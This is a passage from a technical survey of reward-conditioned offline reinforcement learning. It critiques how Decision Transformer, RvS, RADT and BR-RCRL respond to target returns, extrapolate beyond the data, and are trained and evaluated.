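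The last row shows a weakness of the measure. A policy that tracks the target perfectly up to 40 and then stays at 40 scores 30.6, not much better than a policy that ignores the target. If the data stop at 40, most of the error comes from targets that perhaps no policy trained on those data could reach, so the score is a poor measure of how the policy responds to targets it could reach.

The error also penalises a policy for earning more than its target, such as 60 when asked for 20. This suits a designer who wants a game opponent of a set strength, but a user who just wants the highest return has no reason to mind the excess. Because Yang and Zhang's formula uses one achieved score per target, apparently the average over the 30 episodes, a policy that earns 0 half the time and 100 the other half would have zero error at a target of 50.

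### What one score at one target leaves out

Most papers on reward-conditioned policies report one score per dataset, at a single target. In the table, the second and third policies both score 60 at a target of 60, and all four policies score 40 at a target of 40.

Real networks can also have similar scores but respond differently to the target return. Nguyen and colleagues ran RvS and Decision Transformer with the expert's return as the target and averaged the scores over ten training runs. On Walker2d medium-replay, RvS scored 54.0 and Decision Transformer 53.4, yet their sweeps on this dataset, described below, look completely different. When Yang and Zhang removed a small convolution layer from their own model, the return-alignment error on the medium datasets rose from 9.2 to 14.2, while the benchmark score fell only from 87.7 to 87.2.

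The choice of target can change the score greatly. Emmons and colleagues tuned the target for each dataset, whereas Nguyen and colleagues gave RvS the expert's return on every dataset. On HalfCheetah, RvS then scored 16.2 on the medium data and −0.4 on medium-replay, the latter slightly worse than random actions. *Decision ConvFormer* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) lists RvS scores of 41.6 and 38.0 for the same two datasets. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gap between their scores and the original RvS scores to Emmons and colleagues' tuning.

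Kim and colleagues tried six targets for their own model and for Decision Transformer, and reported the best of the six scores for each. The targets were multiples of Chen and colleagues' defaults, up to 20 times the default on the locomotion tasks. For Hopper, 20 times the default would be a return of 72,000, about twenty times an expert's return. Such a target works more like a setting that the experimenter adjusts to get a good score than a description of the desired outcome.

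Tuning the target this way breaks the offline premise because it requires many trials. Reporting only the best of six targets also hides the failure a user should worry about most, since a policy that collapses at five targets can score the same as one that does well at all six. A fixed rule such as "ask for the best return in the dataset" needs no trials, but Nguyen and colleagues found no single rule that suited RvS on every Walker2d dataset. The best target they tried was 0.8 times the dataset's maximum return on medium and 1.0 times on the other two.

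Researchers can still use a sweep to study a method, as long as they don't treat the best score in the sweep as the score an offline user would get.

### Collapse and stability on Walker2d

Nguyen and colleagues ran two diagnostic experiments, one on the data and one on the architecture. In the first, they trained RvS and Decision Transformer on the three Walker2d datasets and tested them with a range of target returns that extended well past the best return in each dataset.

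With the medium and medium-expert data, RvS's achieved return held steady at targets above any return in the dataset. With medium-replay, it rose with the target, peaked near the dataset's best return and then dropped quickly. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the distribution of returns. Most medium-replay episodes have low returns, so the network gets little training signal about what to do when the target is high. This explanation fits Brandfonbrener and colleagues' coverage argument.

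The same paper's benchmark table suggests the pattern is less regular than the Walker2d curves imply. On HalfCheetah, RvS did very badly with the medium data too when given the expert's return as its target. On Hopper medium-replay, which should be a hard case, it scored 87.7 at that target. Distance from the data may be part of the reason. Plain imitation scores about 43 on HalfCheetah medium and 77 on Walker2d medium, so a target of 100 is a much longer extrapolation on HalfCheetah.

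RvS's stability with the medium data might also be due to the data rather than the method. A single policy produced all of the data, so the returns are close together and the target explains little of the variation in the logged actions. Training on such data does little to make the network's action depend strongly on the target, and a weak dependence does less harm at high targets.

Decision Transformer held steady on all three datasets. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that this was due to *attention*, the operation with which a transformer combines the tokens in its input. For each position $i$, attention computes a weighted average

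$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1,$$

where $v_j$ is a vector computed from token $j$ and the network calculates the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ afresh for every input. In Decision Transformer, the target can only affect the action through the weight that the latest state's position gives to the return tokens. If the states and earlier actions already predict the next action well, the network can give the return tokens a weight near zero and still have a low training loss. A strange target then does no damage, because almost none of it reaches the output. In RvS, the target is one of the inputs to the first layer, alongside the state, and there is no such weight that can shut it out.

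Nguyen and colleagues tested this with *DT-Concat*, a variant that differs from the stable model only in its input format. It joins the return and the state at each time step into one token, so that attention cannot use the state without the return. Over ten training runs, DT-Concat's achieved return correlated strongly with the target, but it degraded quickly when the target exceeded the returns in the data.

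This casts doubt on the most natural reading of Decision Transformer's flat curve. The model may be stable at high targets because it makes little use of the target, and in that case it has not learned anything about how to earn more. Such stability helps avoid disastrous results, and Nguyen and colleagues' remedy aims for a similar plateau by training RvS to stay close to logged actions when the target is high. But raising the target on such a model is not a useful way to get a higher return.

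Another possible explanation for the DT-Concat result lies in the architecture. Decision Transformer turns the return $R$ into a token by multiplying it by a learned vector $w$ and adding other learned terms $c$. It then applies *layer normalisation*, which shifts and rescales the token so that its entries have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When $R$ is very large, $wR$ dominates $c$, and normalisation removes the scale of $wR$. The token therefore approaches a fixed vector, so doubling an already very large target barely changes it.

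If the return and the state share a token, the same arithmetic removes information about the state when the target is very high. The term $wR$ is then much larger than the part that encodes the robot's posture, so after normalisation the token is nearly the same in every posture. A walking robot that gets no information about its posture falls over. At moderately high targets only some of this information would be lost, but that would still make falls more likely.

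The two explanations imply different behaviour for targets within the range of the data. If attention gives the return tokens almost no weight, changing the target should have little effect even within that range. If normalisation caps the effect of a large return, the policy can follow targets within the range and level off only far above it. Experiments that vary Decision Transformer's target return have found both sensitivity and insensitivity to it. In 2021, Chen and colleagues reported almost exact matches between requested and obtained returns on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but in 2026 Yang and Zhang found "almost no sensitivity" to the target on HalfCheetah.

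### How networks extrapolate a single number

Two general results about neural networks bear on these curves, although neither involves policies. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied feedforward networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is a patchwork of linear pieces. Xu and colleagues proved that along any direction $v$ away from the origin, the prediction settles into a straight line. For a step of length $h$ further out,

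$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \;\to\; \beta_v\, h \quad\text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where the slope $\beta_v$ depends on the training data and the direction. The deviation from that slope shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The proof covers very wide two-layer networks trained with squared loss in small steps. In experiments with other depths, widths and training settings, the predictions became linear almost as soon as the input left the training range. Straight-line fits to them had an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) above 0.99.

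A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so its output eventually becomes linear along any straight line, even one that doesn't pass through the origin. A target sweep follows such a line because it changes only the target and keeps the state fixed. Each of the policy's motor commands therefore ends up rising or falling steadily with the target.

Suppose that in some posture the network outputs a motor command of 0.5 at a target of 80, that the command rises by 0.02 per point of target, and that the motor accepts at most 1. At a target of 90 the command is 0.7, which may be what a slightly faster gait needs. At 105 it reaches the motor's limit, and at 180 the network outputs 2.5. At high enough targets, the target outweighs the state in determining which units are active, so the slopes are the same in every posture. Each joint with a nonzero slope then pushes at full force in one direction,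 whatever the robot is doing. This would produce a collapse like the one Nguyen and colleagues saw in RvS, but their sweeps don't confirm this explanation because they record returns, not motor commands.

Linear extrapolation also explains when asking for a higher return than the data contain could work. In Srivastava and colleagues' example, a faster ball needs a harder hit, and if that relation is close to linear, a ReLU network may extend it correctly. Xu and colleagues proved that a network learns a linear function everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction around the origin. When they restricted some inputs to positive values, or held one constant, the network often extrapolated even a linear function badly. Logged data for a policy rarely meet the condition, because returns on these tasks tend to have one sign and some combinations of state and return never occur, such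 as a robot on its back with a high return-to-go.

The second result points to a different outcome. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy photographs or sketches of objects. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions moved towards a constant, which was usually close to the best prediction that ignores the input. That prediction is the average of the training labels under squared error, and the overall frequency of each class under a classification loss.

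According to Kang and colleagues, this happens because unfamiliar inputs produce features that match the later layers' weight matrices poorly, so the signal shrinks as it passes through those layers. The output then depends mostly on the *biases*, constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. Together, the biases produce an output close to the best constant prediction. The pattern has exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network.

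This result does not explain the plateau, because a policy that reverts to the constant takes the average logged action in every state. For a robot whose legs swing back and forth, the average motor command may be close to zero, and the robot would fall. A target sweep would then show a collapse. A plateau requires a network that stops responding to the target but keeps responding to the state.

The result may also not apply to a single number that keeps growing, because Kang and colleagues restrict their claim to inputs with many dimensions and their theory assumes inputs of limited size. A sketch of a dog lacks the textures that the features respond to, so the features shrink. A target of 180 lies further along a direction that the network already uses, so the signal is more likely to grow. Xu and colleagues' straight-line result is therefore the better guide for RvS. In Decision Transformer,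 attention and normalisation alter the signal before the return can have that effect. Neither result gives a reason to expect the achieved return to follow the target up to expert level, except where the right action changes linearly with the return.

### How much transformers use the return

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, looked directly for indifference to the target return. They trained Decision Transformer on the medium-replay data for Ant, a four-legged robot, and measured how much attention the latest state token gives to each kind of token in the first layer. Most of the weight went to states and very little to returns. Attention weights are only a rough guide to influence, since a small weight on a large vector can still matter, but the agent's behaviour was consistent with them. The researchers also ran 100 episodes at each target and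 plotted the remaining return, which ends at zero if the agent earns exactly the requested amount. For every target, it fell in a nearly straight line and ended far below zero, because the agent kept collecting reward at about the same rate after reaching the target.

In this experiment, Tanaka and colleagues spaced seven targets evenly between the bottom 5% and the top 5% of logged returns, all well within the data. Decision Transformer hardly responds to these ordinary targets on Ant medium-replay, so its stability at high targets there would not be evidence of extrapolation.

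Tanaka and colleagues' own model, RADT, makes the return hard to ignore. It removes the return tokens from the main sequence and feeds them in by two other routes. The first is an attention step in which state and action tokens attend only to returns, so the weights on the returns must add up to one. The second multiplies and shifts each state or action token by amounts computed from the return at the same time step. Tanaka and colleagues measure the mean absolute error on a scale where the lowest of the seven targets is 0 and the highest is 100. A policy that ignored its target and always earned 50 would have an error of 28.6.

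| Dataset | Decision Transformer | RADT |
|---|---|---|
| Ant medium-replay | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 17.0 | 10.6 |
| Ant medium | 37.3 | 26.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 36.9 | 36.3 |

The average error over all twelve robot datasets is 19.5 for Decision Transformer and 10.8 for RADT. Each of RADT's two steps reduces the error on its own. On Ant medium-replay, RADT had 19% of Decision Transformer's error with only the multiply-and-shift step, 42% with only the attention step, and 15% with both.

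The data matter at least as much as the architecture. On HalfCheetah, Decision Transformer tracks target returns well when trained on the medium-replay dataset, which has a wide spread of returns, but tracks them worse than a constant policy when trained on the medium dataset. RADT does no better on the medium data. Tanaka and colleagues say the models overfit to the region where most of the data lie, because returns in that dataset are extremely unevenly distributed. This may also explain part of the disagreement between Chen and colleagues' HalfCheetah sweep and Yang and Zhang's. The range of targets matters too, because Yang and Zhang go up to expert level, more than twice what the medium policy earns.

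Making a model respond to its target could make it more fragile at targets beyond the data, as DT-Concat was. Results on HalfCheetah medium-replay give this some support. RADT had a quarter of Decision Transformer's error inside the data's range, but over the full D4RL range Yang and Zhang measured a return-alignment error of 50 for RADT and 31 for Decision Transformer. A policy that always earned a return of 40 would also have an error of about 31, so an error of 50 suggests that RADT's return fell at high targets. RADT had the lower error on the other eight locomotion datasets in the same comparison, so this isn't a general rule.

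Kim and colleagues' results on two datasets also count against a simple trade-off between using the target return and being stable when it is high. Their Decision ConvFormer replaces attention with convolution filters, which mix each token with its close neighbours using fixed learned weights. They tested how much the trained models relied on each input by setting it to zero. On Hopper medium, zeroing the returns reduced Decision Transformer's score only slightly and the convolutional model's by more than 40%. If they zeroed the raw return, they were also asking for no reward, which should lower a responsive policy's score. Yet when they raised the target beyond the data on Hopper medium and on one AntMaze task, the convolutional model lost far less performance than Decision Transformer. The same sweep also shows that Decision Transformer isn't always as steady as it was on Walker2d.

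Two papers from 2026 by one group question whether the return belongs in the sequence at all. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the argument starts from the countdown. Because each return-to-go equals the previous one minus a reward, a list of the last $K$ returns-to-go contains the same information as the latest one plus the $K-1$ rewards before it:

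$$(R_{t-K+1}, \dots, R_t) \;\Longleftrightarrow\; (R_t,\; r_{t-K+1}, \dots, r_{t-1}).$$

If the observations and actions already contain everything else relevant to the decision, the policy needs only $R_t$ alongside them, and past rewards add nothing.

Wang and colleagues tested two ways of acting on this. Hiding the older return tokens from attention changed scores by only −0.7 to +1.5 points across the nine locomotion datasets. The second method removes returns from the sequence entirely, so the transformer reads only states and actions, and the latest return scales and shifts the resulting vector just before the network predicts the action. This raised the average score from 75.0 to 82.6, with nearly half of the total gain coming from Hopper medium, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4. Since hiding the old returns had almost no effect, the improvement probably comes from how the current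 return enters the network, or from the shorter sequence, rather than from discarding redundant information.

In *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, Wang and colleagues extend the idea to Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robotic hand, where the theory fits less well. Scaling and shifting by the current return did not work, and the best results came from attention between the states and the whole series of returns. They suggest that rewards on these tasks jump abruptly, so that past rewards reveal events that are hard to see in the states, which would mean the older returns are not redundant.

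They also tried joining the return to the state, as in DT-Concat. This failed with the raw number, so they used a linear layer to expand the return to 64 numbers, joined those to the state, and passed the result through another linear layer. This version averaged 45.6 on six Adroit tasks, compared with 32.2 for Decision Transformer. Two linear layers in a row can only compute what a single linear layer can, so if the raw number went through the same kind of encoder, both versions could represent exactly the same policies. The difference must then come from training, for instance from how strongly the return affects the encoder's output at the start.

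Neither of the 2026 papers includes a target sweep, so their higher scores could come from a better response to the target or from better imitation, with the target playing a small part. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* lists a Hopper target of 7,200, twice Chen and colleagues' near-expert value. With that target, the model trained on medium data scored 99.4, so it didn't collapse, but without scores at lower targets, nobody can tell whether the high target affected the score.

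## The Bayesian reparameterisation and how it is trained

RvS and Decision Transformer both take the target return as an input, and Ding and colleagues think the problem starts with this input. A return is a single number, which gives the network no information about how earning 100 relates to earning 90 or nothing. A flexible network may therefore learn a separate rule for every return level, a tendency Ding and colleagues call *RTG independence* (RTG is short for return-to-go). To the extent that this happens, the network learns nothing about high targets from the many low-return episodes in a log, and its behaviour at a high target depends on the few episodes that earned that much.

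The ordinary training loss does nothing to prevent this. Grouped by return, it is

$$-\sum_{R}\;\sum_{i:\,R_i=R}\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i,R),$$

and each inner sum contains the policy at one return level only. Any connection between levels has to come from the network's shared weights.

In real networks, the weights connect the return levels to some extent. RvS receives the return as a number rather than a label, so targets of 99 and 100 usually produce nearly the same action. The indifference that Tanaka and colleagues found in Decision Transformer on Ant is the opposite fault, because an indifferent model follows much the same rule at every target. Some networks may therefore tend toward RTG independence, but not all reward-conditioned policies have it. As direct evidence for RTG independence, Ding and colleagues report that Decision Transformer scored about the same after they removed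 most of the low-return episodes from its training data.

The Bayesian reparameterisation relies on the fact that return levels are mutually exclusive. If an agent took an action and earned 0, it did not earn 100, so that visit is evidence about how often the action leads to 100. To use this evidence, a model has to predict returns from actions, the reverse of what an ordinary reward-conditioned policy does. Bayes' rule then turns these predictions into a policy.

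### Two networks and an energy

Ding and colleagues' method, BR-RCRL, has an *action model* $\beta_\theta(a\mid s)$ and a *return model* $\beta_\theta(R\mid s,a)$. The action model imitates the logged actions without regard to return. It must allow actions to be sampled and their probabilities to be computed exactly, as a Gaussian distribution would.

The return model takes a state and an action and gives a probability for each of $N$ return levels, or *buckets*, spaced evenly between a minimum and a maximum:

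$$b_i = V_{\min} + i\,\frac{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}{N-1}, \qquad i = 0,\dots,N-1.$$

The network computes a score $z_k$ for each bucket, and a *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. These add up to 1, so one bucket can gain probability only if others lose it. When the logged return falls in some bucket, a training step raises that bucket's score in proportion to $1-p_k$ and lowers every other score in proportion to its own $p_k$. An episode that earned nothing therefore directly lowers the estimated chance of earning 100 with the same action. In an ordinary reward-conditioned policy, the same episode serves only as an example for a target of 0.

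To combine the two networks, Ding and colleagues use an *energy-based model*. As Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, explain, such a model gives every option an energy, and an option's probability is proportional to $e^{-\text{energy}}$. The energy of an action, given a state and a return, is

$$E_\theta(a\mid s,R) = -\log\beta_\theta(a\mid s) - \log\beta_\theta(R\mid s,a).$$

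An action has low energy if it is common in the data and often leads to the requested return. Taking $e^{-E}$ gives the product of the two probabilities, and dividing by the sum over all actions gives the policy:

$$\beta_\theta(a\mid s,R)=\frac{\beta_\theta(a\mid s)\,\beta_\theta(R\mid s,a)}{Z_\theta(s,R)},\qquad Z_\theta(s,R)=\sum_{a}\beta_\theta(a\mid s)\,\beta_\theta(R\mid s,a).$$

This is the Bayes formula for the ideal conditional policy, with networks in place of the true probabilities. The *normalising constant* $Z_\theta$ is the model's estimate of return coverage.

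### An example with two actions

Suppose that in some state the behaviour policy goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and that the return is 0, 50 or 100.

| Return | Probability after left | Probability after right | 0.7 × left | 0.3 × right | Sum ($Z$) | Policy's probability of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.350 | 0.060 | 0.410 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.315 | 0.120 | 0.435 | 0.28 |
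| 100 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.035 | 0.120 | 0.155 | 0.77 |

With a target of 100, the energy is 3.35 for left and 2.12 for right, so the policy goes right with probability $0.12/0.155$, or about 0.77. Going left earns 27.5 on average and going right earns 60, so the policy earns about 52.7 on average. This is more than the behaviour policy's 37.3 but less than it would earn by always going right.

A target of 150 has no row in the table. Adding a bucket for it doesn't help, because no visit ends there and every training example lowers its score. If training stops when the bucket's probability is 0.0002 after left and 0.0001 after right, the policy goes right 18% of the time. If those two probabilities are swapped, it goes right 46% of the time. Both models fit the data equally well, so the problem of zero divided by zero remains, although it is harder to see because the softmax never outputs exactly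 zero.

The range of the buckets also limits which returns the model can represent. For the simulated robots, Ding and colleagues use 80 buckets covering returns from 0 to 1,200, with later rewards discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. An expert on HalfCheetah earns about 12 per step, for a discounted return of about 1,200, so the model cannot represent a return clearly above expert level there. An expert on Hopper earns about 3.6 per step, for a discounted return of roughly 360. More than 50 of the 80 buckets are therefore above expert level and probably contain almost no data.

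### The loss that compares actions

BR-RCRL keeps the ordinary training loss, $\mathcal L_0=-\sum_i\log\beta_\theta(a_i\mid s_i,R_i)$, but computes the probability from the two networks. This requires $Z_\theta$, the average of $\beta_\theta(R\mid s,a)$ over actions from the action model. Continuous actions can't be summed over one by one, so Ding and colleagues estimate $Z_\theta$ from a sample $A'$ of 256 actions drawn from that model. In the two-action example, the estimate would typically be within about 0.01 of the true 0.155. It is much less reliable when only rare actions lead to the return. If these make up one in a thousand of the model's actions, a sample of 256 misses them all 77% of the time.

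Up to a constant, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal L_0=-\sum_i\left[\log\beta_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)+\log\frac{\beta_\theta(R_i\mid s_i,a_i)}{\sum_{a'\in A'_i}\beta_\theta(R_i\mid s_i,a')}\right].$$

The term $\log\beta_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$ is plain imitation. The fraction is a form of *InfoNCE*, a loss that *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced for learning features of speech, images and text. InfoNCE trains a model to pick out a real example from a set of decoys. In BR-RCRL, the model is given a state and a return, and must distinguish the action that preceded the return from actions that the action model proposed.

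The action model's probability cancels out of the fraction. Singh, Tu and Sindhwani (2023), in *Revisiting Energy Based Models as Policies*, study this type of loss for robot policies. In the correct version, each candidate's weight is $e^{-E}$ divided by the sampler's probability of proposing it. BR-RCRL's decoys come from $\beta_\theta(a\mid s)$, so the division leaves only $\beta_\theta(R\mid s,a)$. Singh and colleagues prove that the corrected loss leads to the right distribution as data accumulate, even if the sampler is still learning. A popular earlier version without the correction is in general wrong even with infinite data.

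Dai and Du advise making the decoys similar to the real data, since the model learns little from decoys that are easy to spot. Actions drawn from the action model are plausible in the current state, so the return that followed the logged action is the main thing that distinguishes it from the decoys.

### Why the loss on returns is needed

Van den Oord and colleagues show that InfoNCE determines the scores only up to a multiplicative constant for each context, which in BR-RCRL is the state and the return. If the return model multiplies all its probabilities for a return $R$ in state $s$ by a factor $g(s,R)$, the factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator.

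The return model has less freedom than this, because its probabilities must add up to 1 for each action. But in the two-action example there is still a wrong model that $\mathcal L_0$ cannot distinguish from the true one:

| Return | True, after left | True, after right | Wrong, after left | Wrong, after right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.040 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.878 | 0.780 |
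| 100 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.023 | 0.180 |

All four columns add up to 1, apart from rounding. The two models have the same ratio of left to right in every row, so they give identical policies at targets of 0, 50 and 100 and have the same $\mathcal L_0$. But the wrong model gives the coverage of 100 as 0.07 instead of 0.155, and the average return after left as 46 instead of 27.5. These errors matter because BR-RCRL chooses its target at run time from the estimated probabilities of the returns.

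The requirement that probabilities add up to 1 would in principle rule out the wrong models if there were many actions whose return distributions differed enough. But similar actions tend to have similar return distributions, so $\mathcal L_0$ alone probably leaves the scale poorly determined.

Ding and colleagues therefore add the ordinary log-likelihood of the logged returns:

$$\mathcal L_1=-\sum_i\log\beta_\theta(R_i\mid s_i,a_i),\qquad \mathcal L=\mathcal L_0+\lambda\,\mathcal L_1.$$

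$\mathcal L_0$ compares actions for a given return, so the factor $g$ cancels. It does not cancel in $\mathcal L_1$, which compares returns for a given action. Ding and colleagues call $\mathcal L_1$ essential because it makes the model learn how the return levels depend on each other.

The return model also provides a value estimate, because the mean of $\beta_\theta(R\mid s,a)$ is the average return after taking $a$ in $s$ and then following the behaviour policy. Many standard reinforcement-learning methods estimate the same quantity. BR-RCRL learns it from complete logged returns rather than by dynamic programming, so it still has trouble with stitching.

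### Discrete actions and the published settings

For Atari games, where the agent chooses from a short list of actions, one network can output the joint distribution $\beta_\theta(a,R\mid s)$ through a single softmax with one entry for each pair of action and bucket, so a game with 18 actions and 51 buckets needs 918 entries. Dividing the entries for a target return by their sum gives the policy for that return, as in the table for the two-action example. With this softmax, $\mathcal L_0$ needs no decoys.

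In this discrete form with $\lambda=1$, the total loss is the negative log *pseudolikelihood*, a standard statistical objective that measures how well each variable can be predicted from all the others. Dai and Du note that minimising it recovers the true distribution given enough data, as long as every combination of values has positive probability. An unseen return violates this condition.

| Setting | Simulated robots | Atari |
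|---|---|---|
| Buckets | 80, from 0 to 1,200 | 51, from 0 to 10 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Weight $\lambda$ on $\mathcal L_1$ | 1 | 20 |
| Training steps | 70,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Batch size | 512 | 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.00025 |
| Time per decision | about 8 ms | about 3 ms |

Ding and colleagues use the same settings for every task within a benchmark. On Atari, with a discount factor of 0.95, a point scored 100 decisions from now counts for 0.6% of a point scored immediately, so a high target return specifies points scored soon rather than a high final score. The range from 0 to 10 also excludes negative returns, although Pong subtracts a point whenever the opponent scores.

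The Atari settings also include an "action penalty" of 0.5 and an update interval for a *target network*, which is a slowly updated copy of a network, used in dynamic-programming methods for stability. Neither $\mathcal L_0$ nor $\mathcal L_1$ requires a target network, so the Atari program may contain more than the two losses.

### Searching for a continuous action

An ordinary policy network outputs an action directly. For the simulated robots, BR-RCRL has only an energy function at run time and must search for an action with low energy. Ding and colleagues take the search procedure from *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (2021), a method for imitating demonstrations with energy-based models:

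1. Draw a large set of random actions from the allowed range.
2. Compute the energy of each one and turn the energies into probabilities with a softmax.
3. Draw a new set of the same size from these actions, with replacement, so that low-energy actions appear many times.
4. Add random noise to every action, clip the result to the allowed range and reduce the noise level for the next round.
5. Repeat from step 2. After the last round's energies, return the most probable action.

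The procedure needs no derivatives of the energy. *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* uses three rounds by default, with 16,384 actions in each, and the noise starts at 0.33 and halves each round. Ding and colleagues use five rounds of 65,536 actions, and their noise starts at 0.5 and falls by only 10% per round. Each decision therefore requires about 328,000 energy evaluations. A graphics processor can do these in parallel, so a decision takes only about 8 milliseconds, and an episode of 1,000 steps takes about eight seconds. Ding and colleagues list the extra computation as a limitation but consider it acceptable.

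Random search quickly gets harder as the number of action dimensions grows. On a simulated particle task, the version in *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* failed beyond five dimensions. Hopper has three motors, but HalfCheetah and Walker2d have six. A regular grid of 65,536 points in six dimensions has about 6.3 values per dimension, slightly fewer than the 7.0 that 16,384 points give in five. The search is therefore probably close to its limit on the six-motor robots. A search that follows the gradient of the energy solved the particle task reliably up to 16 dimensions, and Ding and colleagues suggest gradient-based search for harder cases.

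Returning the lowest-energy action also changes the policy, because the Bayes formula describes a random choice of action. In the two-action example with a target of 100, sampling from the formula chooses right 77% of the time, while a search that finds the lowest energy always chooses right. This raises the average return from 52.7 to 60. With a target of 50, the search would always choose left. Some of the performance on continuous tasks may therefore come from picking the most probable action rather than from the conditional distribution itself.

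### Where an advantage could come from

With unlimited data and networks that can represent any function, BR-RCRL has no advantage at a supported target, because both methods learn the same policy. The true conditional policy minimises both the ordinary loss and $\mathcal L_0$, and the true return distribution minimises $\mathcal L_1$.

Limited data alone do not separate them either. Let $n$ be the number of visits to a state, $n(a)$ and $n(R)$ the numbers with action $a$ and with return $R$, and $n(a,R)$ the number with both. If lookup tables replace the networks, the Bayesian estimate is

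$$\frac{n(a)}{n}\cdot\frac{n(a,R)}{n(a)}\bigg/\frac{n(R)}{n}=\frac{n(a,R)}{n(R)},$$

which is exactly the ordinary one. This undercuts Ding and colleagues' example with three high-return samples, none of which contains a certain action. A Bayesian lookup table also concludes that this action never leads to the high return.

Any gain must therefore come from *inductive bias*, the way a network generalises where the data leave the answer open. Ding and colleagues likewise credit the use of one network for all states. A return model might learn from thousands of ordinary visits which features of a posture and a movement affect the return, and then need only a few examples to connect these features to the top bucket. That is plausible, but the hidden layers of an ordinary policy also learn from every visit, so the size of the benefit has to be measured.

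Competition between buckets also doesn't teach the model their order. In $\mathcal L_1$, a visit that earns 95 lowers the score of the bucket for 100 by the same rule as a visit that earns nothing, and relabelling the buckets at random would leave the loss unchanged. The model can learn from low returns that a high return did not occur, but the loss doesn't teach it that an action that often earns 80 is more likely to earn 100 than one that often earns 10. A network would need that sort of knowledge for a target beyond the data.

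Research on classifiers has compared the same two designs for decades. A *discriminative* classifier predicts the label from the input, while a *generative* one models the input for each label and applies Bayes' rule, as BR-RCRL does with actions as labels and returns as inputs. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) compared logistic regression, which is discriminative, with naive Bayes, which is generative. They found that logistic regression has the lower error in the limit of unlimited data, but that naive Bayes may need much less data to approach its own, higher error limit. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) extends the theory to more than two classes, where the number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of input features for naive Bayes and in proportion to the number of features for logistic regression.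 Naive Bayes needs fewer samples because it assumes that the features are independent within each class. BR-RCRL doesn't assume this, so these results don't carry over to it.

Modern generative classifiers can also handle unfamiliar data better than discriminative ones. In the main comparison in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025), generative models did best on all five benchmarks, where the test data differ from the training data. On photographs of birds whose background usually matches the species, their accuracy on the hardest group was 79.4%, against 32.2% for standard training. Li, Kumar and Pathak explain that a generative model has to account for the whole image, not only the background. They also construct cases where the discriminative method does better, and conclude that neither method is always best.

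This explanation hardly applies to BR-RCRL. The return model has only a single number to model, and both networks still take the state as input, so both can rely on misleading features of the state.

A closer comparison is *Generative Value Classifier* (Swerdlow, Dong and Finn, 2026), which applies Bayes' rule in the other direction. It trains a network to predict the action from the state and the return, then combines it with a model of returns in each state to estimate an action's value. On a simulated task where a robot arm assembles a frame and hangs a wrench on it, the method succeeded about 85% of the time. Without the loss for predicting actions, the same architecture succeeded 45–50% of the time. With that loss but without its link to the returns, it succeeded about 70% of the time.

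The choice of what a network predicts can make a large difference. But Swerdlow and colleagues gained from using dynamic-programming targets to train a return-conditioned action model, which is the component that Ding and colleagues replace. Their result therefore gives no reason to think that predicting returns from actions is better in general.

### The causal argument

Ding and colleagues also defend their design with a causal graph in which the state influences the action, and the state and action together influence the return. BR-RCRL's networks follow this causal direction, whereas an ordinary reward-conditioned policy predicts a cause, the action, from its effect, the return. They argue that models that follow the causal direction are more robust when the data distribution shifts, and that a user causes such a shift by entering a high target. They describe the target as an "intervention".

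A user who asks a reward-conditioned policy for a return of 100 wants to know which actions tend to precede that return. This is ordinary conditioning, not an intervention in the usual causal sense. An intervention would set the return by force, as if someone rewrote the score after the game. It would not affect the earlier action, so the right prediction for that action would be plain imitation, $\beta(a\mid s)$.

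A shift towards high targets also leaves the true conditional policy $\beta(a\mid s,R)$ unchanged. It only moves the queries to a region where data are scarce, and they are equally scarce for BR-RCRL's return model. The causal design is useful in practice if the action model changes, because one could replace $\beta(a\mid s)$ and keep the return model. But this works only if later behaviour stays the same, because the return model assumes that the behaviour policy picks every later action. It becomes outdated as soon as the agent acts better than the behaviour policy.

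## Choosing a target that can still be reached

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a target picked by hand can be too low as well as too high. The same target can also be too low at one point in an episode and too high at another. BR-RCRL's return model estimates how likely each return level is from the current state, so the program can choose the target itself and revise it at every step.

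### Adaptive inference

Ding and colleagues call their rule *adaptive inference*. The user sets one probability, $\delta$, which is 0.1 in the published settings for both benchmarks. At each step, the program does the following:

1. Draw a batch of actions from the action model $\beta_\theta(a\mid s)$.
2. Average the return model's distributions over these actions. This estimates $P(R\mid s)$, the returns that the behaviour policy would get from the current state.
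3. Find the highest level that the behaviour policy would still reach or exceed with probability at least $\delta$:
$$r_\delta(s)=\max\{r : P(R\ge r\mid s)\ge\delta\}.$$
4. Choose an action given a return of at least $r_\delta(s)$, using the energy
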